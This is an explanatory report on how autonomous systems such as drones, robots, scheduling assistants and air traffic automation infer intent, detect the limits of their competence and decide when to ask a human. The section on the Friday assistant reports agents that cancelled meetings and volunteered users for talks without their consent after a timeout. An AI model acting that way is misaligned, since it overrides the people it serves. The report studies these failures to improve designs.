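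The drone assistant in *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) helps little while the pilot might be heading for any of several places, and more as the pilot's movements make the destination clearer. When the pilot is landing, it mostly corrects the drone's position. During an inspection, it does more to turn the drone to get the whole target platform in the camera's view.

A system that waits until it can predict the person's goal with confidence gives little help early on. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) describe a robot that instead chooses movements useful on average across all the goals the person might have. If two cups stand side by side, it can start moving towards both before the person's choice is clear. In their user study, people finished faster and with less input than they did with a method that predicts the goal first and then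 blends the person's input with the robot's. But their ratings were mixed, and some described a trade-off between staying in control and getting the task done quickly.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a drawback to weigh against the benefit of proactive help. An operator who dislikes the help may resist it, and the system may then misread the resistance as evidence that the operator has a different goal.

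Blending can also produce a command that breaks a limit even when both inputs stay within it. If the operator steers left of a radio mast and the machine steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into the mast. A system that blends commands therefore has to check the blended command against its limits, not only the two inputs.

### When only the person knows the goal

The methods described so far treat the operator as someone who acts while a machine watches. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the two as players in the same game. Both receive the same reward, but only the operator knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a range of possibilities for what that might be and narrows them down as the game goes on.

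Since the machine's mistakes lower the person's reward too, the person has a reason to teach it, which can change how they should act. Suppose the blood drone's operator dislikes flying over a school, but the school is closed today, so the direct route is best. An operator working alone would take that route, but one who knows the drone is learning might spend an extra minute going round the school so that the drone avoids it on later flights. The machine also has a reason to ask questions and sometimes, as in the off-switch game, a reason to let the person stop it.

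Critics object that this assumes too much about people. An operator may not know exactly what they want, or may be too busy to teach. The machine also has to identify which actions are meant as lessons. If it treats the direct flight over the closed school as a lesson, it will infer that flying over schools is fine, when the operator was only trying to deliver blood.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied machines that don't know whether a person is trying to teach them. They proved that in games with a shared reward, it is more robust to take the person's actions literally, as attempts to get the job done. This is an argument for caution about the cooperative model, which Dragan helped develop.

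*Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) raises a deeper problem, which is that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a way of falling short of it. In the drone example, setting β to −1 describes an operator who reliably picks the worse option, and two turns west then make the laboratory 98% likely. Such an operator is implausible, but the turns alone don't rule one out. The designers therefore have to build in some assumptions about people, and the system cannot tell from behaviour alone whether those assumptions are wrong.

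### Telling the machine what to do

The system has much less to work out when the operator can state the goal. But an operator in charge of several aircraft has no time to spell out every movement. Playbook, an approach that Christopher Miller and others developed for uncrewed vehicles, borrows from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players know what it involves and what they may decide for themselves.

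Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate, and what the subordinate then has to do. The examples here are for the blood drone.

| The supervisor gives | Example | The machine's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get the samples to the hospital | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly the southern detour | Follow the plan whatever comes of it, or report that it can't |
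| Something to avoid | Stay out of the closed zone | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | Pass over the bridge | Include it, or report that it can't |
| A policy | A minute's delay matters more than 2% of the battery | Choose whatever scores best under the policy |

Operators can combine these, so a goal can come with limits. If a machine can't both reach the hospital and stay out of the zone, its duty to report means it should report the conflict before take-off and leave the choice to the operator.

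Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator selects a play such as "airfield denial", which means stopping an enemy from using an airfield. The software already includes the basic steps of this play, which are flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator must add a target, a home base and two meeting points, and can then let the software plan the rest or specify as much more detail as time allows. The operator can create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that no plan is possible.

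Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* that all this depends on a task model that the operator and the machine share. "Airfield denial" can stand for a long list of instructions because both sides learned beforehand what it means, much as two air traffic controllers have learned what "radar contact" means.

The experimental results are mixed. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people direct simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. When the opponent's tactics were unpredictable, plays helped people win more often and more quickly. People did best when they could switch between plays and manual control, although this added slightly to their workload. Flexible interfaces did better than restricted ones with four robots,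 but not with eight. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), who included Parasuraman, said that the game had only partially validated the idea and called for more realistic tests.

NASA later published a more demanding test, *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018). Six pairs of people shared three or five simulated drones while they watched for vehicles, tracked military ones and fired on the most important targets. They worked manually, with extra tools for managing the cameras, or with three plays. One play prepared an attack by pointing the cameras and putting the laser and missile on standby, but a person still had to fire.

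| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 0.616 | 0.475 | 0.662 |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Time to fire on a target in the city | 64 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Plays had the best overall score, but the difference from manual control was not statistically significant. They also made no significant difference to workload, although reducing it was supposed to be one of their main benefits. The participants were 12 young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had never operated a drone, so manual control may have suited them better than it would suit most people.

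Playbook seems to help with tasks that fit its plays, such as preparing an attack. When no play fits, the operator has to build the plan from smaller pieces or take over, possibly with little time left.

### Language models as readers of intent

Language models accept ordinary sentences, so nobody has to write a play in advance. An operator could type "take these to the hospital and keep well clear of the fire", and a model could produce a route. It would still have to infer how far "well clear" is.

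The evidence on how well systems work out what an operator wants is uneven. Mirsky and colleagues report that language models have succeeded on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. But the results depend on how the task is worded, and a good score doesn't show that a model can keep track of someone's intentions over a long interaction. A model can give a plausible account of what a person wants, then fail to stick to it, or fail to revise it when the person does something that contradicts it. To ask at the right times, a system also needs to be able to tell its good readings of the operator from its bad ones, and it can sound confident without having this ability.

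The main example is a personal assistant that organises someone's week. Suppose the user moves a Friday meeting to make room for a school play. The assistant has to work out whether the user now wants every Friday afternoon free or only this one. The user's message may not make this clear, and if the assistant guesses wrong, it could start declining meetings the user wanted. If several people are involved, it also has to keep track of what each person wants.

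One possible remedy is to use the language model mainly as a translator. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) turns a description in words into a formal model of the situation, then uses inverse planning to calculate how likely each goal is. Mirsky and colleagues suggest a related design for today's agents, in which a language model proposes interpretations and a separate record stores the evidence for each and its uncertainty. An operator could then look up why the drone is set to go to the hospital, and correct it. But a mistake in translation would carry through to the answer. If the description leaves out the crane, the system will be as confident in its wrong answer as it was before.

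Corrections need the most careful interpretation because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, they can concern different things. An operator who tells the drone "not that way" may be objecting to a single turn, or may have noticed that the drone has the wrong destination. The operator may prefer quieter routes in general, or may mean that the drone must never go that way without permission. Only the last meaning sets a limit, and a drone that applies the correction just to the current flight may cross that limit on a later one.

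## How does the system know it has reached its limits?

Once an operator has told the blood drone never to fly a certain way without permission, the drone can obey with a simple check before each change of route: whether anyone has allowed that action in that situation. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) turns this check into a rule for planning software that a plan may never include an action at a level of autonomy nobody has allowed for it. A program can enforce the rule exactly, because it already has both the planned action and the list of permissions.

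Missing permission is usually the easiest limit for a system to detect. Leaving its operating envelope, the conditions in which it is designed and approved to work, is harder to detect because the system has to measure those conditions. The hardest case is when conditions look normal but the system is unsure of its answer, or has reason to be. It then has to estimate whether that answer is wrong, often with the same data and software that produced it.

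Even the permission check can depend on the harder ones, because a drone that misjudges its position will look up the permissions for the wrong place.

### Monitoring the envelope

An envelope monitor compares measured conditions with declared limits. For the blood drone, the limits might be wind below 12 metres a second, visibility above 1 km and a working radio link.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out what the developers of automated trucks would have to show about such a monitor. The truck must classify each condition correctly and recognise when the observed conditions fall outside the permitted ones. Developers should try to prevent such exits, but some are inevitable on open roads. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that also detect an approaching limit and scale back what the vehicle does before its performance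 becomes unsafe. For example, the drone might slow down when the wind reaches 10 metres a second, before it reaches the limit of 12.

Sharp limits cause trouble when conditions stay close to them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose envelope ends at a delay of 250 milliseconds or a humidity of 90%. Near those values, the vehicle could leave and re-enter its envelope many times without detecting it. Outside the envelope, it may still drive normally but be unable to bring itself to a safe stop, and nobody would find out until something else failed. Engineers often deal with rapid switching by using two thresholds. For example, a drone might stop flying when the wind reaches 12 metres a second and start again only when it drops below 10.

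A monitor can check only the conditions that someone declared, and declaring them is difficult for systems that learn from examples. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. Their example is software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Position, speed and weather can all be within limits while something in the image, such as glare on wet tarmac, causes the software to make an error. The envelope may therefore need limits on the images too. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, gives developers only limited guidance on deriving an envelope for the AI component from assumptions about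 the whole operation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show how a system can fail inside its envelope as well as outside it. A Chinese sign is outside the envelope of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the envelope but may appear in only a few of the software's training images. Even when a sign was in the training images, the software may be unable to recognise it because of the training settings the developers chose.

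A check on the car's location would rule out most Chinese signs. The rare sign calls for a test of whether an input resembles the training data, and Dario and colleagues survey several:

- Some tests compare statistics of the new image with those of the training images.
- Others use a network that has learned to compress and rebuild familiar images, and flag any image that it rebuilds badly.
- Others measure how far the activity inside the model is from the activity that training examples produced.
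- The simplest flag any answer in which the model has low confidence.

Each test needs a threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which is about two-armed robots, sets it using only recordings of normal runs. If the designers accept false alarms in 5% of normal runs, they choose the score that only 5% of those runs exceed. Nobody has to collect examples of failure, but this method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

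None of these tests would reliably catch the sign the software failed to learn, because that sign is familiar. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, since a model can cope with some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones. They classify monitors that look for the model's actual errors separately, although in practice the two kinds often use the same techniques.

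### Asking when more than one option remains

A system can also use its uncertainty about which option is right to decide when to ask the operator. A model's raw confidence is a poor guide, because a model with a confidence of 0.9 may be right 90% of the time or only 60%. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the model's confidence against past cases. It produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one option, the system acts. Otherwise, it asks.

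Suppose the blood drone has to choose where to land, and its designers want the set to contain the right place 80% of the time. They calibrate it in three steps:

1. They collect nine past cases in which they know the right landing place, and record the model's confidence in that place each time: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10.
2. They work out how many of these cases the threshold has to cover. The rule is to add one to the number of cases, multiply by the target and round up, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.
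3. They count eight cases down from the highest confidence, which brings them to 0.35. From then on, the drone keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.35.

This works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the top eight. If it is, the set contains the right option. For a target of 90%, the designers would count down nine cases, and the threshold would fall to 0.10.

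| Message from the hospital | Roof | Car park | Garden | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Land here" | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Two options, so ask | Two options, so ask |
| "Land at the usual place" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | One option, so act | Two options, so ask |

A stricter target therefore makes the drone ask more questions. With only nine cases, a target of 95% would force it to keep every option and ask every time. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the drone could be right in nearly all easy cases but in far fewer than 80% of difficult ones.

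### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this use of conformal prediction for robots that plan with language models. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model proposes possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model rates them all. For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest confidence that the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

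In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which it didn't know. The target was a correct plan in 75% of trials. The researchers compared their method with a simpler one that adds options until their combined confidence passes a fixed level. They tuned that level to make the simpler method equally accurate in simulation.

| | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
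|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |

The robot met its target almost exactly, but it needed help in nearly every trial. In another test, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out, and it assumes that the person answers correctly.

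Using a worse language model mainly led to more questions. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options on the list, whatever they were, but the method still reached its target of 85%. The system had to ask in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used the researchers' main model.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce smaller sets, using simulated tasks in which an agent moves objects around a grid. Before training, the model was so often confident and wrong that it had to ask at every step to meet a 95% target. With ordinary training it asked at 12.7% of steps, and with training that also penalised large sets it asked at 9.7%. Both trained versions were right in 98.7% of missions.

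*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the problem of robots that cannot do what they plan. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which works with both images and text, then compares the predicted results with the instruction and picks one or more options from a list that includes "none of the above". If it picks a single movement, the robot makes it. If it picks several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it picks only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and later learns from the corrections.

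Yuan and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that put cups in bins and pegs in holes. The sets contained the right options at least 85% of the time, as intended. In the cup task, a person had to step in or answer a question for 6% of the time, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene. The rates in the harder peg task were 5% and 6%. Asking the vision-language model to reason step by step before rating the options made it classify almost every situation as ambiguous, so the robot asked nearly every time.

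### Learning how much autonomy it has earned

Conformal prediction relies on cases that someone has labelled in advance. A competence-aware system learns during ordinary work, from how its operator responds. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give it four levels of autonomy:

- The person does the task.
- The system asks before each action, and the person approves or refuses.
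- The system acts under supervision, and the person can override it.
- The system acts alone.

The system keeps a list of the levels allowed for each action in each kind of situation. It also estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. From these estimates and the costs involved, it works out the cheapest way to finish the job, counting the person's effort as a cost. The researchers define competence in these terms:

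competence = the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given how the person really responds

Suppose a drone's operator takes one minute to approve a landing. Supervising a landing takes half a minute, plus five more minutes if the operator has to take over. If p is the chance of a takeover, supervision takes 0.5 + 5p minutes on average, so it takes less of the operator's time than approval when p is below 10%. The drone can learn p only by trying supervised landings, and it needs the operator's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that isn't yet allowed.

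The main experiment simulated a delivery robot on a university campus. The robot had to cross roads and open doors, but it didn't know which crossings had poor visibility or what the door colours meant. At first, it could only ask or leave the task to a person at these obstacles. Over 150 deliveries on the same route, the share of its actions at each level changed as follows.

| Level | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
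|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot was choosing the optimal level in almost every situation it could meet on the route. With random routes, reaching that point took about 450 deliveries and 375 responses. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane chose the optimal level in nearly 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses.

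The robot stopped asking because it had learned which actions a person would allow. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) see it as an advantage that a system can respect a limit without knowing the reason. For example, a person might forbid a robot to cross a pavement alone because of black ice that its sensors can't detect.

But the system learns the operator's judgement of its ability, which may be wrong. If an operator trusts the drone too much, the drone will gain too much autonomy. An operator who has stopped watching also leaves the same record as one who is watching and satisfied, because neither overrides the drone.

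The method also assumes that people respond consistently. If a robot can open only doors that it pushes, but can't tell these from doors that it has to pull, people's correct responses will seem random. The robot will then end up relying on more help than it needs, which errs on the side of caution. The later version lets the system distinguish more finely between situations when it can't predict people's responses. Basich and colleagues also did preliminary tests on a prototype vehicle, but most of the evidence that the method works comes from simulation.

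The system could also assess itself. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes indicators of competence based on a machine's knowledge of the world and itself, and its ability to plan and carry out its task. This requires less from the operator but brings back the problem of a system judging its own mistakes.

### Confident errors

Suppose the hospital moves its landing pad from the roof to the car park after the designers finish calibrating the drone. The drone is still 95% confident in the roof, so it keeps only that option and lands there without asking. The calibration does not prevent this mistake because it corrected for the model's overconfidence in the nine old cases, which do not resemble the new one.

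The clearest measurements of this problem come from medicine. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease by producing sets of possible answers, which were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On patients from a different population, the sets contained it only 22–25% of the time. Two of the models still narrowed the answer to a single option for at least 99% of patients. A robot that asked for help only when more than one option remained would almost never have asked, and it would have been wrong about three times in four.

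Good test results don't show which models will fail in this way. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data, found that coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) ranged from 84% to nearly 100% before conditions changed, and from 12% to 100% afterwards.

Robots are likely to meet such changes because parts wear, sensors drift and operators change how they work. One program may pass a temperature in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius. A system can also cause the change itself. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), machines adjust their safety margins to one another. This changes how they move, so the errors that the designers measured earlier may no longer be typical. *SentryVLA* (2026) describes a monitor for robots and treats the monitor's scores as a useful signal on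 physical machines, not as a guarantee.

The guarantee can hold when conditions change. When Wang and colleagues moved their agent to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, it was still right in 98.1% of missions. But the four types of mission stayed the same, so this was a much milder change than a new population of patients.

Language-model agents have a further problem because they work in many steps, and confidence that is accurate for each step doesn't show how far to trust the whole task. If an agent is right at 95% of steps, its chance of getting through ten steps without an error is about 60% when errors are independent. It could be as high as 95% if all the errors fall in the same few tasks, or as low as 50% if no task has more than one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models on tasks of up to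 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps they had taken. Some were overconfident only late in a task, and an average over all steps hid this.

### Independent checks and cautious defaults

One response to changing conditions is to keep recalibrating. Adaptive conformal inference lowers the threshold after the set misses the right answer and raises it a little after a success. *Green SARC* (2026) tested it on a system that limits the cost of AI agents' work. Changed conditions had made the fixed threshold too cautious, so coverage rose from 90% to 98.8% and the system rejected work needlessly. Updating the threshold brought coverage back to 90.0%. The method also restored coverage in the COVID-19 study, but the sets became much less informative, which for a robot would mean asking more questions. The method needs the right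 answer after each decision, and it adapts to new conditions partly by making mistakes in them.

When the right answers for the new conditions aren't available, designers can lower the threshold in advance. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) limited the loss of coverage this way in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, but the prediction sets again grew.

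Basich and colleagues recommend tight initial limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones elsewhere. Under tight limits, the system asks the operator more often than it needs to until its performance justifies looser limits.

Designers can also add a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The drone could compare the landing pad in its camera image with a marker that the hospital controls, or a separate run-time monitor could override the drone near a limit. Such checks help most when they fail for different reasons, because two detectors that use the same dirty camera may miss the same obstacle.

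When real trouble is rare, even a good detector will cause mostly needless stops. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 flights and is beyond its competence on 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of those flights and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others will stop the drone about 59 times, and about 50 of these stops will be needless. If the designers add a second, fully independent detector that is just as good, and stop the drone when either one raises an alarm, they will catch nearly all 10 bad flights but cause about 97 needless stops. Whether one more catch is worth 47 more needless stops depends on what happens when the system stops. The extra stops are easier to justify for a drone that lands at an agreed site and delays some blood samples than for a car that stops in a motorway lane and creates a new danger.

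## When should the system ask, act or hand over?

A system that reaches a limit can stop, but it can also ask its operator for a decision, settle for an option it is allowed to choose alone, act to gain time, or hand over the whole task. Asking makes most sense when the operator would decide better than the system, but operators take time to answer, and some never do.

### Four failures in an office

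In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe a system that at first chose badly between asking, acting and handing over. It gave members of their research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Most often, Friday had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday had to infer the answer from clues such as the user's location.

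The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited however long the user took to reply, and colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a time limit. If the user had not answered after five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. With this rule in place, the assistants made some dramatic mistakes:

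- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One, also after the time limit, volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give.
- One cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had learned too general a rule from its examples.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The time limit stopped the assistant from waiting indefinitely, but the assistant then had to decide with no more information than it had five minutes earlier. The repeated postponements were a separate problem. They happened because Friday followed a rule it had learned correctly, without looking ahead to how 50 postponements would affect everyone else's day.

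Scerri and colleagues concluded that a system should plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Some steps give the decision to a person or back to the machine, and others change the plan to allow more time for the decision. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and decides itself if there is no answer. D stands for a change that allows more time, so H(5)DH(10)A could mean that the agent asks, postpones a meeting after five minutes without an answer, waits up to ten more minutes and then decides.

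To compare strategies, the system needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon each is likely to reply, how much harm a delay would do, and what the drawbacks of arranging more time to decide would be.

### How long to wait

Suppose the operator's decision is worth 10 points and the system's own is worth 6. The operator takes 5 minutes to reply on average, and reply times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the system has waited. Each minute of delay subtracts 0.5 points.

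value of asking and waiting = 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

This is better than 6, so the system should ask. The operator's answer adds 4 points, and 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8, so waiting is worthwhile whenever the mean reply time is under 8 minutes.

After ten minutes of silence, the expected remaining wait is still 5 minutes. Waiting that long would lose another 2.5 points for a gain of 4, and the points already lost are lost either way. The system should therefore keep waiting, however long it takes. Scerri and colleagues show that this holds in general if the chance of a reply stays constant and the penalty for delay does not accelerate.

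In many situations it does accelerate. Two minutes' delay to a meeting is a small nuisance, but after twenty people start to leave. Suppose that the total cost after t minutes is 0.05 × t², which is 0.2 points after two minutes and 5 points after ten. At time t, costs are rising by 0.1 × t points a minute. The chance of a reply is one in five per minute, and a reply adds 4 points, so waiting gains 0.8 points a minute. The two are equal when

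0.1 × t = 0.8, so t = 8

The best strategy is therefore to wait up to 8 minutes and then act. The table compares this strategy with others and adds a case in which the system's own decision would be worth −20, perhaps because it might cancel an important meeting by mistake.

| Strategy | Own decision worth 6 | Own decision worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.0 | −20.0 |
| Wait up to 5 minutes, then decide | 7.9 | −1.7 |
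| Wait up to 8 minutes, then decide | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Wait up to 60 minutes, then decide | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The exact time limit hardly matters when the system's own decision is nearly as good as the operator's. But if the system's decision is much worse, a five-minute limit is a serious mistake, because there is a 37% chance that the operator will not have answered by then. Scerri and colleagues explain Friday's failures in essentially this way. The five-minute rule worked well when Friday's judgement was close to the user's, and very badly when the user's was about ten times as good.

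The calculations assume that the penalty for keeping people waiting grows exponentially, so waiting indefinitely scores very badly. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once scored 14.8, asking the user and later taking back control of the decision scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277.

The weakest assumption here is that the chance of a reply stays constant. If someone who usually answers within five minutes has been silent for half an hour, they have probably not seen the message. The expected remaining wait then grows as the silence continues, so the system should try another channel or take the decision back. Reply times also depend on where the operator is. Friday's users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. At 0.5 points a minute, waiting an hour would lose 30 points to gain 4, so in the example the system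 should not ask someone who is out of the office.

### Buying time

A system can also change the plan so that delay does less harm. Suppose that, after 8 minutes of silence, the system can postpone the meeting so that the harm from delay starts again from zero. This returns it to its starting position, which is worth 8 points, while deciding now is worth 6. Postponing is worthwhile if the postponement itself loses fewer than 2 points.

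Scerri and colleagues found that postponing a meeting to give the user more time to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, because the delay is wasted if the user is unlikely to answer and unnecessary if they are about to. Each postponement of the same meeting also annoys people more than the last, so the researchers gave each one a larger penalty and allowed at most three.

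The improved Friday planned ahead in this way for each meeting. Ten people used it heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four kinds of mistake happened again. The worst problem the researchers report is that Friday sometimes asked its user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is good evidence that the strategies were workable in daily life, but the researchers were among the users, and they had no comparison group. Some people also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, so that their assistant would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

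A simple fixed strategy can sometimes replace elaborate planning. Friday also helped choose speakers for research meetings by collecting bids and deciding when to stop waiting for more. The costs and the pattern of bids were similar each time, so the researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that followed one fixed strategy. On records of three past auctions, the code stopped waiting within a few hours of the time the planner had chosen.

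Users could also set their own limits. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could reserve for themselves all decisions in the last five minutes before a meeting. Friday had to plan around these limits. If they ruled out every action in some situation, Friday treated that situation as forbidden, along with any earlier step that might lead to it. A drone would need to plan ahead in the same way to avoid flying into a narrow corridor whose only exit is through a closed zone.

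Mirsky and colleagues propose transfer-of-control strategies for today's language-model agents, which do much of the work Friday did. They add that these agents must consider whether an action is reversible and whether it is already under way. For example, an assistant that has sent an invitation while waiting for approval can no longer just wait for the answer.

### The Reduced Autonomy Workspace

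In air traffic control, the movement of the aircraft often determines how soon a controller must answer. Nylin and colleagues designed a procedure for such cases, the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, published in 2022. It sets out how automation should consult a controller when it reaches the limit of what it may do alone.

In the opening example, two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are converging. The best remedy is a slight right turn for SAS123, but that would take it too close to the neighbouring sector. If wind and other traffic rule out a change of speed or altitude, the only alternative is a left turn, which breaks no rule but makes the flight longer.

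The procedure has four phases:

1. Identification: the automation detects the conflict, compares the possible turns with the rules, and finds that the best one needs an exception that it cannot arrange.
2. Evaluation: it works out whether to consult the controller, when to do so, and how to present the problem.
3. Perception and response: the controller takes in the request, decides whether the exception is worth pursuing, calls the neighbouring controller if it is, and answers.
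4. Implementation: the automation turns SAS123 right if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, or none comes, it turns SAS123 left.

Whether the automation should ask the controller for help depends on how useful that help would be and how busy the controller is. The automation therefore needs to measure the controller's workload and compare it with a limit. Nylin and colleagues suggest tracking the controller's eyes and analysing how the controller uses the system.

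When the system should ask depends on three times. SAS123 has to start its turn at 10:12, controllers get at least 90 seconds to deal with a request, and this controller wants no request more than five minutes before the turn is due. Nylin and colleagues do not specify durations, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Time | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The earliest moment to ask, which the controller can adjust | 10:07:00 |
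| t2 | The latest moment to ask, a fixed interval before t3 | 10:10:30 |
| t3 | The latest moment at which an answer is useful | 10:12:00 |

If the controller is busy with another aircraft until 10:09, the automation waits and asks then. If the controller is still busy at 10:10:30, the automation turns SAS123 left without asking. A request before t1 might be unnecessary, because the weather or the traffic can change. Early requests would also pile up.

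The interval between t2 and t3 is fixed so that controllers always know how long they have. In this case, though, it also has to cover a call to the neighbouring controller, who may be busy too, so an interval that is long enough to consider the request may be too short to get permission.

How the system should ask depends on the kind of thinking the controller is doing. In Lundberg and Johansson's levels of cognitive control, the automation works mainly on positions, turns and plans, while the controller works mainly on goals and trade-offs. Nylin and colleagues compare two versions of a request. In the first, the automation asks whether it should turn SAS123 left or right to solve the conflict with KLM456. The controller then has to find both aircraft on the screen, work out what is wrong with each turn, and relate this to the sector's goals. In the second, the automation asks whether SAS123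 may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rule allows, to solve a conflict optimally, and adds that it has detected no conflicting traffic there. The controller then only has to decide whether the exception is worth a call.

The second version is longer but probably quicker to answer, because the automation has already done the translation. Nylin and colleagues want designers to choose the level of the requests in advance and keep it constant, so that controllers know what to expect. The timing would still adapt from moment to moment.

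They also consider what would happen if a system handled only some of these matters. If it always asked, and asked at once, its requests would in effect be alarms. If it asked only when the benefit was large enough but ignored timing, it would raise fewer alarms, but still at bad moments. If it timed a request well but worded it badly, the controller would need longer to understand it. That extra time would be hard to predict, so the system's estimates of when to ask would also get worse.

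In Scerri and colleagues' notation, this is roughly H(t)A, where the agent's own choice is the left turn. Waiting does no harm until the turning point, so once the automation has asked, it has no reason to act before then. This works only if there is still room for the left turn after waiting for permission to turn right. Otherwise, the automation would have no safe option if the controller didn't answer.

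### How far the idea has been tested

Nylin and colleagues studied a hypothetical automated system. They scripted the aircraft in a simulator to fly as if the system had instructed them, and no controller answered the system's requests. They also assumed that the system could measure workload, which it would need to do to decide whether and when to ask. *Magnus Nylin*, Linköping University's profile of the lead researcher, describes the research as mostly exploratory, with simple prototypes and workshops.

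The procedure also covers only non-critical cases. If the controller misses a request about SAS123, the aircraft flies some extra miles. Alarms and backup systems would still have to handle anything dangerous.

The same group later tested a variant with two air traffic controllers, who tried prototypes of a digital assistant in a simulator and then discussed the results in a workshop with other experts (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*). Each request had a timer, and the assistant took a default action if the controller did nothing.

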